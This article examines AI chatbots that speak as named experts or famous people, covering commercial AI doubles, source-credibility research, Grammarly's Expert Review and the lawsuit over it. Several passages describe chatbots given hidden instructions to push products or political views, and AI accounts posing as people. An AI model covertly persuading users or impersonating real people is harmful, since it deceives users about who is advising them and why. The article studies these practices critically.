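# When AI speaks as an expert or a famous person: effects on persuasion and responsibility

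## What it means for an AI system to speak as someone else

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to plausibly continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The technique does not tie the output to one speaker, so the same model can answer a question in the neutral style of a reference book, or as Immanuel Kant, a well-known dating coach, or an invented psychiatrist.

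A *simulated authority* is an AI-produced speaker presented as a named figure or an expert. Writers have invented speeches for famous people at least since Plato wrote dialogue for Socrates. Unlike a dialogue or a historical novel, a chatbot replies. It can advise a person at any hour about their own marriage or medication, in a voice they may already trust. This raises the questions of whether the borrowed voice changes what people believe or do, and who is responsible when the advice is bad.

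### Four forms of attribution

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the novel he has spent six years writing is no good.

An AI system gives a *reported view* when it states, in its own voice, what a named person thinks or would think. For example, a general-purpose chatbot might answer, "Kant would probably want you to tell him the truth, since he thought lying was wrong even when it was kind." The reader can doubt that the chatbot has described Kant's view correctly without doubting Kant himself.

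A *named persona* removes that gap. The reply now appears under Kant's name and portrait and reads, "I cannot permit you the lie, however tender your motive." The term covers any simulated authority modelled on a particular real person, living or dead, with or without consent. The chatbot modelled on the philosopher Peter Singer is an example, as are most of the commercial products described below.

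With a *credentialed persona*, an AI speaks as an invented person with professional credentials. An answer might begin, "I'm Dr Helen Marsh, a clinical psychologist. In my experience people forgive honest criticism sooner than flattery they find out about later." Marsh and her experience are invented, but the claimed credentials give the answer the standing of a profession. In a real case, a chatbot called "Emilie" claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry. Such a persona may still appear alongside a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

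If the same paragraph appeared without the notice on an advice forum, under a photograph of a kindly woman of fifty, the AI would be passing for a human expert. The forum's readers would have no reason to ask whether software wrote it. Readers of the Kant chatbot, by contrast, know that Kant is dead, and users who see the notice beside Dr Marsh's answer know that software wrote it, though they may forget or assume that a psychologist at least checked it. A named persona can also pass for the real person, for instance when a professor's AI double answers students' email and nobody tells them.

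### How a persona is made

The easiest way to make a chatbot speak as someone else is to instruct it to. A few sentences in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it replies, are enough to set up a persona. *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) had volunteers design their own chatbots on a website. They entered their own background and the persona they wanted, and the website combined the entries into a list for the model. Character.AI, a platform that lets users design characters by specifying traits and backgrounds, has offered a psychologist, a life coach and a mock Elon Musk. A persona made by instruction alone draws on whatever the model learned in its original training, which includes a great deal about Kant and almost nothing about a coach with a small following.

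Retrieval supplies the model with the person's own words. The software stores the person's writings or past statements as separate passages. When a question arrives, it finds the passages most like the question, either by shared words or by closeness of meaning, and pastes the best few into the prompt. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) includes prompts of this type, written to imitate individual survey respondents. They open with "You are simulating a specific person answering a survey" and then give a profile of the person's behaviour, some background data and a handful of the person's earlier answers. One version tells the model to choose the response most consistent with the evidence if the answer is uncertain, so the simulated person gives an opinion even then.

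Delphi, a San Francisco company, lets experts turn themselves into chatbots. According to Net Influencer's *From Printing Press to Podcast to Digital Mind*, customers connect their YouTube channels, podcasts, social accounts and document folders, and the platform takes in the contents and updates itself when new material appears. An automated interviewer can also ask customers for opinions missing from that material. Replies can include links to the article or podcast they draw on. In *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, the journalist McCracken describes trying a Delphi chatbot of himself that drew on more than 5,000 of his articles, podcasts and posts. The archive had nothing on current matters such as Apple's forthcoming headset software, and much of it concerned products that no longer existed.

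The third method is further training, or *fine-tuning*. The developer or operator trains the model on the person's texts, adjusting its internal parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Delphi began this way, when its co-founder Dara Ladjevardian fine-tuned a model on a book by his grandfather, an Iranian businessman who could no longer answer questions after a stroke. Onix (2026), a Montreal company that licenses the knowledge of named experts, announced in September that it would build small language models around individual experts. Fine-tuning can capture a manner of speaking that a few retrieved passages would miss, but it leaves no passage to link to, so readers have a harder time checking where an answer came from.

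Press reports blur these methods by routinely describing a chatbot as "trained on" someone's books. According to Net Influencer, Delphi does not train its models on customers' content, so in its case "trained" probably means that somebody loaded the books into a searchable store. In all three methods, the software produces an answer that resembles the person's past answers, and the real person does not consider the question. How often the software's answers match what the person would say (its *fidelity*) should be measured case by case.

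Operators can limit what an AI double talks about. Delphi sells a strict setting that keeps a double to topics covered by its source material and gives a stock reply to everything else. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts how well such controls can work. In Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?*, he calls unpredictability a "deep feature" of how these models are built.

### Who is involved

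When an AI system speaks as an expert or a famous person, up to four parties are involved. The developer trains the model, the operator builds the product and sets up the persona, and the user talks to it. The fourth party, if there is one, is the real person whose name the persona uses.

Sometimes one person fills two of these roles. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) recounts how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, used Anthropic's model Claude to make a double of himself from his interviews, public writing and internal messages, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. Allaire is both the operator and the person named. On Character.AI, a user may write the persona and then confide in it. The commercial cases involve more parties. The spiritual teacher Gabby Bernstein said of her chatbot that "only I could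 control that", but Gizmodo's *Self-Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots* objected that she had handed it over to Delphi. Delphi in turn builds on language models, so at least three people or organisations help produce any sentence that a subscriber hears in Bernstein's voice.

An AI system may also speak as someone who had no part in making it. Delphi asks customers for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, to stop them from cloning other people, but it has itself made chatbots of Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein and Joan of Arc. This has happened to living people too, when Grammarly's Expert Review feature attached writers' names to automated comments on users' drafts.

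### The trade in paid expert chatbots

By 2026, AI doubles of real people were an ordinary consumer product. Delphi raised $16 million in 2025 in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a wave of self-help authors were selling access to doubles of themselves. Gizmodo and Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* (2026) both summarise that report. The newsletter FutureParty gives figures for the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam. Steno.ai, the company behind the motivational speaker Tony Robbins's chatbot, advertises its reach on a page headed *Pricing that scales with your influence*. Newer entrants include the television presenter Karamo Brown, whose wellness app is described by AI Directory, and the medical experts on Onix. Gadget Review's *Onix Promises Affordable Expert AI Advisors* lists the Onix prices.

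| Whose double | Price to the user | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hussey, dating coach | $39 a month | over 1 million conversations, 1.9 million minutes of voice calls | Gizmodo |
| Tony Robbins, motivational speaker | $99 a month | 3,302 people reached | Gizmodo; *Pricing that scales with your influence* |
| Gabby Bernstein, spiritual teacher | $199 a year | no figure | Gizmodo |
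| David Ghiyam, spiritual teacher | from $1 a month | 39,000 followers, 1.19 million messages | FutureParty |
| Greg Buzek, retail analyst | $30 a month | no figure | The Straits Times |
| Lenny Rachitsky, business writer | no figure | about 100 conversations a day | The Straits Times |
| Karamo Brown, television presenter | $14.99 a month, as part of an app | no figure | AI Directory |
| Onix's medical experts | $100 to $300 a year | no figure | Gadget Review |

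Hussey's call minutes come to about three and a half years of continuous talk. But Hussey's figures are self-reported, and Robbins's come from a company advertising its services, so they are better evidence that people use these products than of how much they use them. The figures also measure different things. A million conversations might come from a few thousand devoted subscribers or from many people who each tried the product once.

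An hour of private coaching with Ghiyam costs $15,000, so the appeal of an AI double to buyers is clear. Experts, in turn, pay to run their doubles. When McCracken wrote about Delphi in 2025, its paid plans cost $79 to $2,499 a month, and experts kept at least 85 per cent of what their doubles earned. Steno.ai's standard plans cost $500 to $2,000 a month, plus a percentage. Some audiences still prefer the expert. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings but found that the students wanted to meet him.

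### Why a speaker's name might change minds

Ladjevardian thinks people pay because they are more likely to adopt what they hear from someone they trust. He told Net Influencer that the double of his grandfather gave him no information he couldn't have found elsewhere, but that it came from someone he trusted. He has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the idea is respected in social psychology, where it is called *source credibility*: how expert and how trustworthy an audience considers a speaker. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale set out those two components in 1953. Expertise concerns whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness whether the speaker is likely to tell it.

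Expertise and trustworthiness are both perceptions, and users can misjudge either when a chatbot simulates an authority. A user may credit the chatbot with Hussey's seventeen years of coaching experience when it has only a record of that work. The user may also trust Hussey's motives without considering those of the company that runs the software.

Credible speakers generally persuade more, though high credibility can backfire. The best-known account of when credibility matters is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about a message. The model describes two ways a message can change an attitude: a central route, in which people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues that have little to do with the arguments, such as the speaker's title, fame or good looks.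 People are more likely to take the central route when they are motivated and able to think about the message. In one experiment, undergraduates heard about a new exam policy that would begin in either one year or ten, and those it would affect thought harder about the case for it. People who are tired, distracted or unfamiliar with the subject rely more on peripheral cues. Attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer and guide behaviour more.

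A title such as "psychologist" can affect readers differently depending on how hard they are thinking. A reader who is barely paying attention may take the title as reason enough to agree. A moderately interested reader may read more closely because a psychologist wrote the piece. Someone thinking hard may treat the psychologist's opinion as one piece of evidence among others, and may also question whether the psychologist exists. People who consult a paid AI double about their own divorce are strongly motivated, which favours careful thinking (the "central route"), but they may also be too upset to judge the advice well. The elaboration likelihood model alone does not establish which effect is stronger.

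### How a source-label experiment works

To test whether the named source affects persuasion, researchers keep the words of a message the same and change only the *source label*, which is whatever readers are told about who produced it, true or not. Participants first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a claim, such as "friends should always be honest about each other's work". Everyone then reads the same short argument for it, below a line that names either a clinical psychologist or an AI model, chosen at random for each participant. Afterwards, participants rate the claim again, and the difference between a person's two ratings is that person's *attitude change*.

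Suppose two groups of 200 people read the same argument, one labeled as a psychologist's and the other as an AI's. Both groups start with an average attitude score of 50. The "psychologist" group rises 8 points to 58, and the "AI" group rises 5 points to 55. The label accounts for the 3-point difference, because people were randomly assigned to a label and the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The 5-point rise that both groups share could come from the argument or from people's tendency to change their answers when asked the same question twice. A third group that reads something irrelevant would show how much comes from repeating the question.

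Chance can have a large effect on the measured difference between labels. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a plausible amount, then with 200 people in each group the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points either way. A measured difference of 3 points could then reflect a true effect anywhere from −1 to 7. With 1,000 people in each group, the range shrinks to roughly 1 to 5. A small experiment that finds "no effect" of a label may therefore have missed a real one. Experiments that test a line of text above a paragraph also give only indirect evidence about the effect of months of phone calls with a familiar voice.

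### Four views of the effect

People disagree about what happens when an AI speaks under someone else's name. Some argue that this hides who is really doing the persuading, so a company's message delivered under a trusted name escapes the scrutiny it would otherwise get (*laundering of influence*). Others worry more about *authority bias*, where readers who see an expert's name give a claim more weight than its actual source has earned. A more hopeful view is that a name helps readers keep a *critical distance*, because advice from "Kant" is visibly one man's opinion, while the same advice from an anonymous chatbot can look like plain fact. Still others think the name hardly matters, because readers respond to the arguments and would be persuaded about as much whoever was supposed to be speaking.

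## The view that a borrowed name hides who is doing the persuading

Imagine a sleep specialist who licenses her name to an app. Subscribers ask her AI double why they wake at four in the morning, and it answers in her voice, drawing on her books and lectures. Then the company behind the app signs a deal with a maker of magnesium tablets and adds a line to the prompt telling the double to recommend the tablets to anyone who mentions waking at night. Subscribers cannot see the prompt, so as far as they can tell, a doctor they admire has started recommending magnesium.

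People who worry about the laundering of influence would compare this to money laundering, in which a criminal passes cash through a legitimate business until it looks like ordinary income. In their view, subscribers trust the specialist because others can check her record and because she would lose patients and professional standing if she gave bad advice. They trust the double equally because it has her name and face, but software has no patients or standing to lose. The company decides what the double says, and subscribers don't see it doing so. They therefore take a sales pitch for a doctor's opinion, without the suspicion they would have of an advertisement.

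Even if the tablets work, this view holds that the company has wronged its subscribers, because they judged the advice with false information about who was giving it and why. The hidden purpose can also be much milder than a paid recommendation. An operator that lives on subscriptions has a reason to make its doubles agreeable and to keep people talking, even if the real expert might stop once a client had heard enough.

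A persona also makes a slant harder to spot. If a general-purpose chatbot began praising one brand of tablet, some users would wonder why. But users expect an AI double of an opinionated expert to have opinions, so the same praise would not stand out.

### Why it matters who stands behind the words

Philosophers call it *testimony* when someone believes something because another person says so. People learn their own dates of birth this way, and most of what they know about medicine. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, argues that language models cannot provide it. The essay starts from the idea that two identical texts can deserve different responses, depending on the thinking that produced them. For example, "This bridge will hold" deserves more trust from the engineer who inspected the bridge than from a passer-by.

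Someone who makes a public claim stakes some reputation on it. Listeners roughly track who has been right, often by subject, so they go to one friend about mathematics and another about a quarrel. They can also ask the speaker what she meant or how she knows, and trace a claim to its origin. In the essay's example, David wants to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness instead of the two he thought he had. On this account, a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and readers can do none of these things with it.

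Personas can make it easier to repeat David's mistake. A user might ask the doubles of a dating coach, a psychiatrist and a philosopher the same question, and feel reassured when all three agree. But if the doubles run on the same language model, they may agree because of a tendency in that model.

The argument is strongest for claims that readers cannot check for themselves. Nobody can test "most of my patients sleep better within a week" by reading it closely, and it has no value as evidence unless somebody had patients and kept count. One reader of the essay replied that characters in a live-action role-playing game have no reputations either, and described a game they had joined in which players, speaking in character, worked out the rules of a magic system by solving a logic puzzle. Those players did not need reputations, because anyone can test the solution to a puzzle.

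Some people do have a stake in what a double says. If Matthew Hussey's double gave dreadful dating advice, he and the company that runs it would presumably lose subscribers. An expert who licenses a double stakes their reputation on the product as a whole, though hardly on each sentence. People who never agreed to a double have as much reputation to lose but no control over what the double says.

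### Dennett's counterfeit people

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic about "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that can pass for human beings online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, includes long extracts from the essay.

Dennett argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Whoever controls many convincing fake people can hold the public's attention, play on its fears and persuade it to accept policies that make it even easier to manipulate. Alternatively, people may stop paying attention. Even if everyone learned reliable ways to expose the fakes, he expected enormous damage to trust, much as forged banknotes make shopkeepers wary of genuine ones.

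He wanted laws against making counterfeit people and against passing them along. AI companies would mark their output with something like the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that lets photocopiers recognise banknotes. Phones and computers would interrupt a marked message with a warning. Anyone who removed the mark would face "horrific penalties", and developers would be liable for misuse of their products. Three years later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, pointing out that anybody's appearance can now be faked for almost nothing.

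Some readers thought Dennett had undermined his own earlier position. His "intentional stance" held that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. If people find it useful to treat a chatbot as a person, why shouldn't they? One commenter on Daily Nous answered that this usefulness is dangerous because certain people benefit when the rest of us take the fakes for real. Another noted that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person.

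Dennett's unease about counterfeit people may have been partly about imitations of real people. *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, from Philosophical Disquisitions, suggests that some of this unease came from DigiDan, a project in which Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a language model on his writings. The article treats such simulations as one of many kinds of counterfeit person.

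His remedy, though, is better suited to AI that passes for human than to a labelled double. Subscribers to the sleep specialist's app already know they are talking to software, so they would learn nothing new from a warning on the screen. The warning would also omit the fact they most need to know, that a tablet company paid for the recommendation. Anyone who accepts the laundering argument should want operators to disclose their interests as well as the fact that an AI is speaking.

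### Grammarly's Expert Review

The best-documented case of borrowed names involves Grammarly, a writing assistant with a claimed 40 million daily users. Its parent company, Superhuman, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), customers who submitted a draft saw the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from" a named person, with a short biography. Brief comments such as "Sharpen the opening" or "Lead with personal stake" appeared beside passages under that person's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button to insert sample text.

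The names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the journalist Kara Swisher and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Some of the people named, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist author bell hooks, were dead. Superhuman had not asked any of the people in the complaint for permission.

The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, tested the feature after learning that it used his name. Users could not choose a reviewer. For an article about a protest, the software gave him John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. It suggested opening with sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers, and linked this advice to the style of Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*. Newton asked why anyone would "launder such anodyne advice"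 through Carreyrou's persona, and answered that plenty of people would love to write like Carreyrou but nobody is trying to write like Grammarly. He also thought Swisher's supposed advice was nothing like the blunt suggestions she had given him in real life.

A disclaimer stated that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement, but Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page. According to *Grammarly's CEO defends putting AI editorial suggestions into the voices of real writers*, the Verge editor Nilay Patel complained that check marks beside the names had made them look official.

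A Superhuman spokesman argued that the feature claimed no endorsement, and that the experts appeared because their published works were publicly available and widely cited, according to *Grammarly disables controversial AI expert feature after backlash* (2026). The chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, later told Patel that using the experts' names was attribution. Futurism quotes him as saying that anyone who uses a writer's content should credit the writer, and that "to attribute you, you have to use your name". He called the charge of impersonation "quite a big stretch".

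A tool that described how *Bad Blood* opens its scenes, and suggested trying the same, would be reporting on a book that a reader could look up. A commenter on Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* argued that a company could lawfully sell an editing service based on the rules in Strunk and White's style manual, and name them, without paying their heirs. He also thought that "inspired by" is a conventional way to signal that the person had no part in the work.

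But users saw the name first and the word "inspired" only after clicking. The comment beside the text seemed to come from a named persona, while the explanation behind it seemed to report that person's view. Crediting people also implies that they did what they are credited with. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist whose name the feature used, never suggested asking whether Meta was "quietly leveraging this intimate information". Language Log quotes her calling the sentence clunky and its point weirdly unspecific. It is also unclear how much the software consulted anyone's work. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* quotes the company as saying that the feature was based on information from "third-party LLMs" (other companies' language models).

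Expert Review fits most of the laundering argument. Superhuman, whose own name carried less weight, attached its advice to the reputations of people who had not vouched for it, and it chose the names and wrote the instructions out of users' sight. But the case lacks evidence that the names influenced anyone. Nobody surveyed users on whether they thought King or Angwin had read their drafts, or whether they accepted more suggestions because of the names. The advice was also too bland to serve much of an agenda beyond selling subscriptions.

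Newton also conceded that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a draft the way he would. The chatbot will do this without his permission, payment to him or a disclaimer. He thought Expert Review was slightly worse because Grammarly had turned this ability into a paid feature with a list of real people. Another difference, on the laundering argument, is that users who type Newton's name into a chatbot know where the name came from, whereas Grammarly's customers had not asked for Carreyrou and the software presented him as the person suited to their piece.

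### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

The feature ran for about seven months before it attracted much notice. Wired reported on it on 4 March 2026, and two days later The Verge found its own editors among the experts. Superhuman first offered to let people opt out by email. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, the writer Maureen Ryan (2026) objected that this left the people harmed to stop it themselves. People also had to know about the feature to opt out, and Sagan, who is dead, could not. On 11 March the company disabled Expert Review, apologised and said it would rethink the feature to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented".

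Angwin sued the same day in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. She had learned about her double from Newton's article. She proposes to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, at least several hundred people by her estimate, with a subclass for residents of New York. The complaint makes four claims:

- Under California's common law, Superhuman appropriated people's identities for its own advantage, without consent and to their injury.
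- Under section 3344 of the California Civil Code, it knowingly used their names in a product, or to sell one, without prior consent.
- Under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, it used the names of living people for trade or advertising without written consent. The provision dates from 1909.
- If those claims fail, it unjustly enriched itself and should give up the money.

Angwin also asks for damages and for a court order against further violations. The first three claims rest on the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts this right with copyright, which concerns whether a company copied someone's creative work. That contrast weakens Superhuman's first defence. Angwin's articles are public, which may matter to a copyright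 claim but does not show that she agreed to lend her name to a product.

The complaint makes one part of the laundering argument when it says that a student who followed the feature's advice and got a bad grade might blame Angwin, who had nothing to do with it. It also alleges, "upon information and belief", that Superhuman designed the feature to make customers believe the experts were involved. Lawyers use that phrase for something the plaintiff believes but has yet to prove. The suit is meant to protect the people named, and its proposed class doesn't include customers who were misled about whose advice they were buying.

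Mehrotra has said that the claims are without merit and that the company will fight them. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists John G. Koeltl as the judge.

### Ghostwriters and spokespeople

A defender of AI doubles can reply that people have always spoken in other people's names. Presidents employ speechwriters, celebrities hire ghostwriters for their memoirs, and companies send press officers to speak for them. Few listeners feel cheated when they learn that a president did not write every line.

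This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testimony requires speakers to have written their own words. A president who delivers a speech adopts it, whoever drafted it. She had a chance to change it, and critics will quote it back to her for years. A press officer improvises, much as a double does, but has a name and a job to lose. If the press officer makes a public mistake, the employer will hear of it and can correct it.

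Most AI doubles lack these safeguards. Nobody reads the replies before they go out, and a popular double sends too many for anyone to check. At ten seconds each, the 1.19 million messages reported for David Ghiyam's double would take about 3,300 hours to read, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The conversations are also private. A double could tell one subscriber to leave her husband and another, in the same situation, to stay, and neither the expert nor the two subscribers would discover the inconsistency. A licensed double is therefore rather like a press officer who was briefed once and never supervised. Operators could partly address this by having experts review samples of conversations. Links to the source material, which Delphi offers, at least let users check what the expert has really said.

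An operator's interests can also differ from the expert's, and the operator can add its own purposes to a double without the expert noticing, as in the magnesium example. A speechwriter who was paid by a third party to add lines to a speech would be betraying the president. The comparison doesn't apply to Expert Review, because there was no employer to give a briefing. Expert Review was closer to publishing a letter over someone's signature and explaining elsewhere that the person hadn't signed it.

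### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

This shows that a borrowed name can conceal an operator's purpose. There is also some evidence on the separate question of whether concealment makes persuasion more effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

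For eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject arose naturally. The other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of this second group to finish with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation was part of the final survey, which about four in five of the 632 answered.

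The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, these shifts would be about 0.7 and 7 points. The researchers estimate that, if the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of hints would have shifted 1 per cent of votes and the single conversation 21 per cent.

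Part of the gap arose because the hidden arguments rarely appeared. The hidden instructions produced a mention of basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw one, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even participants who received the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

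These results count against a strong version of the laundering view, on which influence depends on hiding the persuader's purpose. People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their ratings reflected this, yet it still influenced them a great deal. Hiding the purpose also worked only partly, since participants in the hidden campaign were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

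However, the experiment did not test a borrowed name. The chatbot spoke as an ordinary assistant on an unfamiliar service, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of concealment, because the open conversation contained far more argument. A source-label experiment would test that effect more directly. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts with invented identities on Reddit, which comes closer to using false credentials, though not to using a real expert's name.

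A smaller trial by Velez and colleagues is more relevant to paid doubles. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to half the participants and to give the rest a balanced account. The undisclosed slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the later campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks afterwards. The chatbot did not have to wait for the subject to come up, and neither would the sleep specialist's double, since its users come to talk about sleep.

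It is unknown whether her name would add to the effect. In the main experiment, people who already trusted the service moved a little more than people who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Velez and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that hidden persuasion must show up in what a chatbot says, because outsiders can send it the same questions over time and look for a change. Auditors could test an expert's double the same way if they had its earlier answers or the expert's own writings for comparison. If the specialist's books never mention magnesium but her double recommends it every night, someone can ask the company why.

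## The view that an expert's name makes people trust too much

An expert's AI double can mislead people even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the sleep specialist's app takes no money from tablet makers, and a subscriber asks her double whether he can halve his dose of a prescribed sedative. The double gives a plausible answer based on her lectures, which never covered that drug. He would have called his pharmacist if the same answer had come from an unnamed chatbot, but he doesn't because it came with the specialist's name and face.

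The concern is authority bias, or trusting a message too much because of the name attached to it. This can happen without a hidden agenda, so the concern would also apply to an AI double run by a charity. The evidence starts with 75 years of experiments on human speakers, in which researchers changed the name on a message and people's opinions changed too.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested students in an advanced history course at Yale. The students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came as a guest lecturer and asked them to read four short articles, each with its author or publication named at the end.

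Hovland and Weiss prepared two versions of every article, one for and one against, from essentially the same facts. For each topic they chose one source they expected students to trust and one they expected them to distrust, and they attributed each version to either source. Some students read an article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, which argued that a practical atomic submarine was possible, while others read the same article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. The students' ratings matched the researchers' expectations, with 94 per cent considering Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent Pravda.

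The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. "Net change" is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which a student moved away.

| Question | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | New England Journal of Biology and Medicine | 22.6% | a mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
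| Is a practicable atomic submarine possible yet? | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | Pravda | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | Bulletin of the National Resources Planning Board | 22.9% | an anti-labour newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | Fortune magazine | 12.9% | a film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

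The names had no detectable effect on what students learned. Students answered 84 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82 per cent after reading a distrusted one. But the names did affect whether students thought an article's conclusion was justified. Among those who had not already agreed with the article's position, 50 per cent thought so when it carried a trusted name, compared with 37 per cent when it carried a distrusted one.

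Four weeks later the gap had largely closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12 and 14 per cent respectively. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the speaker. Later researchers tested this idea.

The experiment had no unsigned articles for comparison, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name raised agreement or Pravda's lowered it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. If they were right, their result mostly reflects distrust, and a chatbot might gain little from an expert's name unless its users would otherwise reject its claims. The effect may also not hold for every topic. On the cinema question, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune, perhaps by chance or because students thought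 a film columnist would know about cinemas.

### How large the effect is, and for whom

Pornpitakpan found in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) that credible speakers were generally more persuasive across five decades of these experiments, but estimates of their average advantage depend heavily on which experiments are included. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, calculated that the difference between an expert and a non-expert explained 16 per cent of the variation in persuasion. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.87 standard deviations, or 17 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20. But they averaged only studies that reported significant findings, which tends to inflate the estimate.

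A later analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), found a smaller effect. It combined 53 sets of data on about 4,500 people, from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message. Immediately afterwards, people who heard from a credible source agreed more than people who heard from a non-credible one, by 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical method. That is 7 or 8 points on the same scale. About two weeks later, the gap had fallen to 4 or 5 points. Even these figures probably overstate what an expert's name would add to a chatbot's persuasiveness, because the comparison was with sources that people actively doubted.

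The average combines audiences that responded very differently. When people had no opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the subject, the source effect was 0.75 standard deviations, or 15 points. When they already had an opinion, it was between 0.24 and 0.33 standard deviations. This is the best evidence for taking authority bias seriously in AI doubles, since people tend to consult experts about things they don't understand and haven't made up their minds about.

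How much people care about the issue may also matter. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes the exam policy experiment mentioned earlier, in which 145 University of Missouri students heard a recorded case for a compulsory final exam. Some believed it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a class at a local high school. The arguments were either strong, such as evidence that the exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere, or weak, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and later got a prestigious job.

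Students who thought the exam was ten years away agreed significantly more with the commission than with the school class. For students who expected to sit it themselves, the source made no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments mattered more. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Whether the endorser was a sports star or an ordinary citizen had more effect on people with little stake in the product.

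The Missouri students could judge an argument about exams because they knew about exams. A man asking about his own sedative may care about the answer but be unable to assess the argument for it, so he would have to rely on something else, such as the expert's name. The evidence that people are hard to sway with a name when an issue affects them may therefore not apply to him. There is little research on people in this position. Only two of the data sets that Kumkale and colleagues collected, with 80 people in total, involved an issue that was personally important and on which people had no prior opinion. The source effect in those was large, at 0.73, but 80 people are too few to settle the matter.

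### Reasonable deference

None of these experiments shows that people trust experts too much. Someone who believes a cardiologist over a neighbour about chest pain is being sensible, and nobody has time to check every claim they come across.

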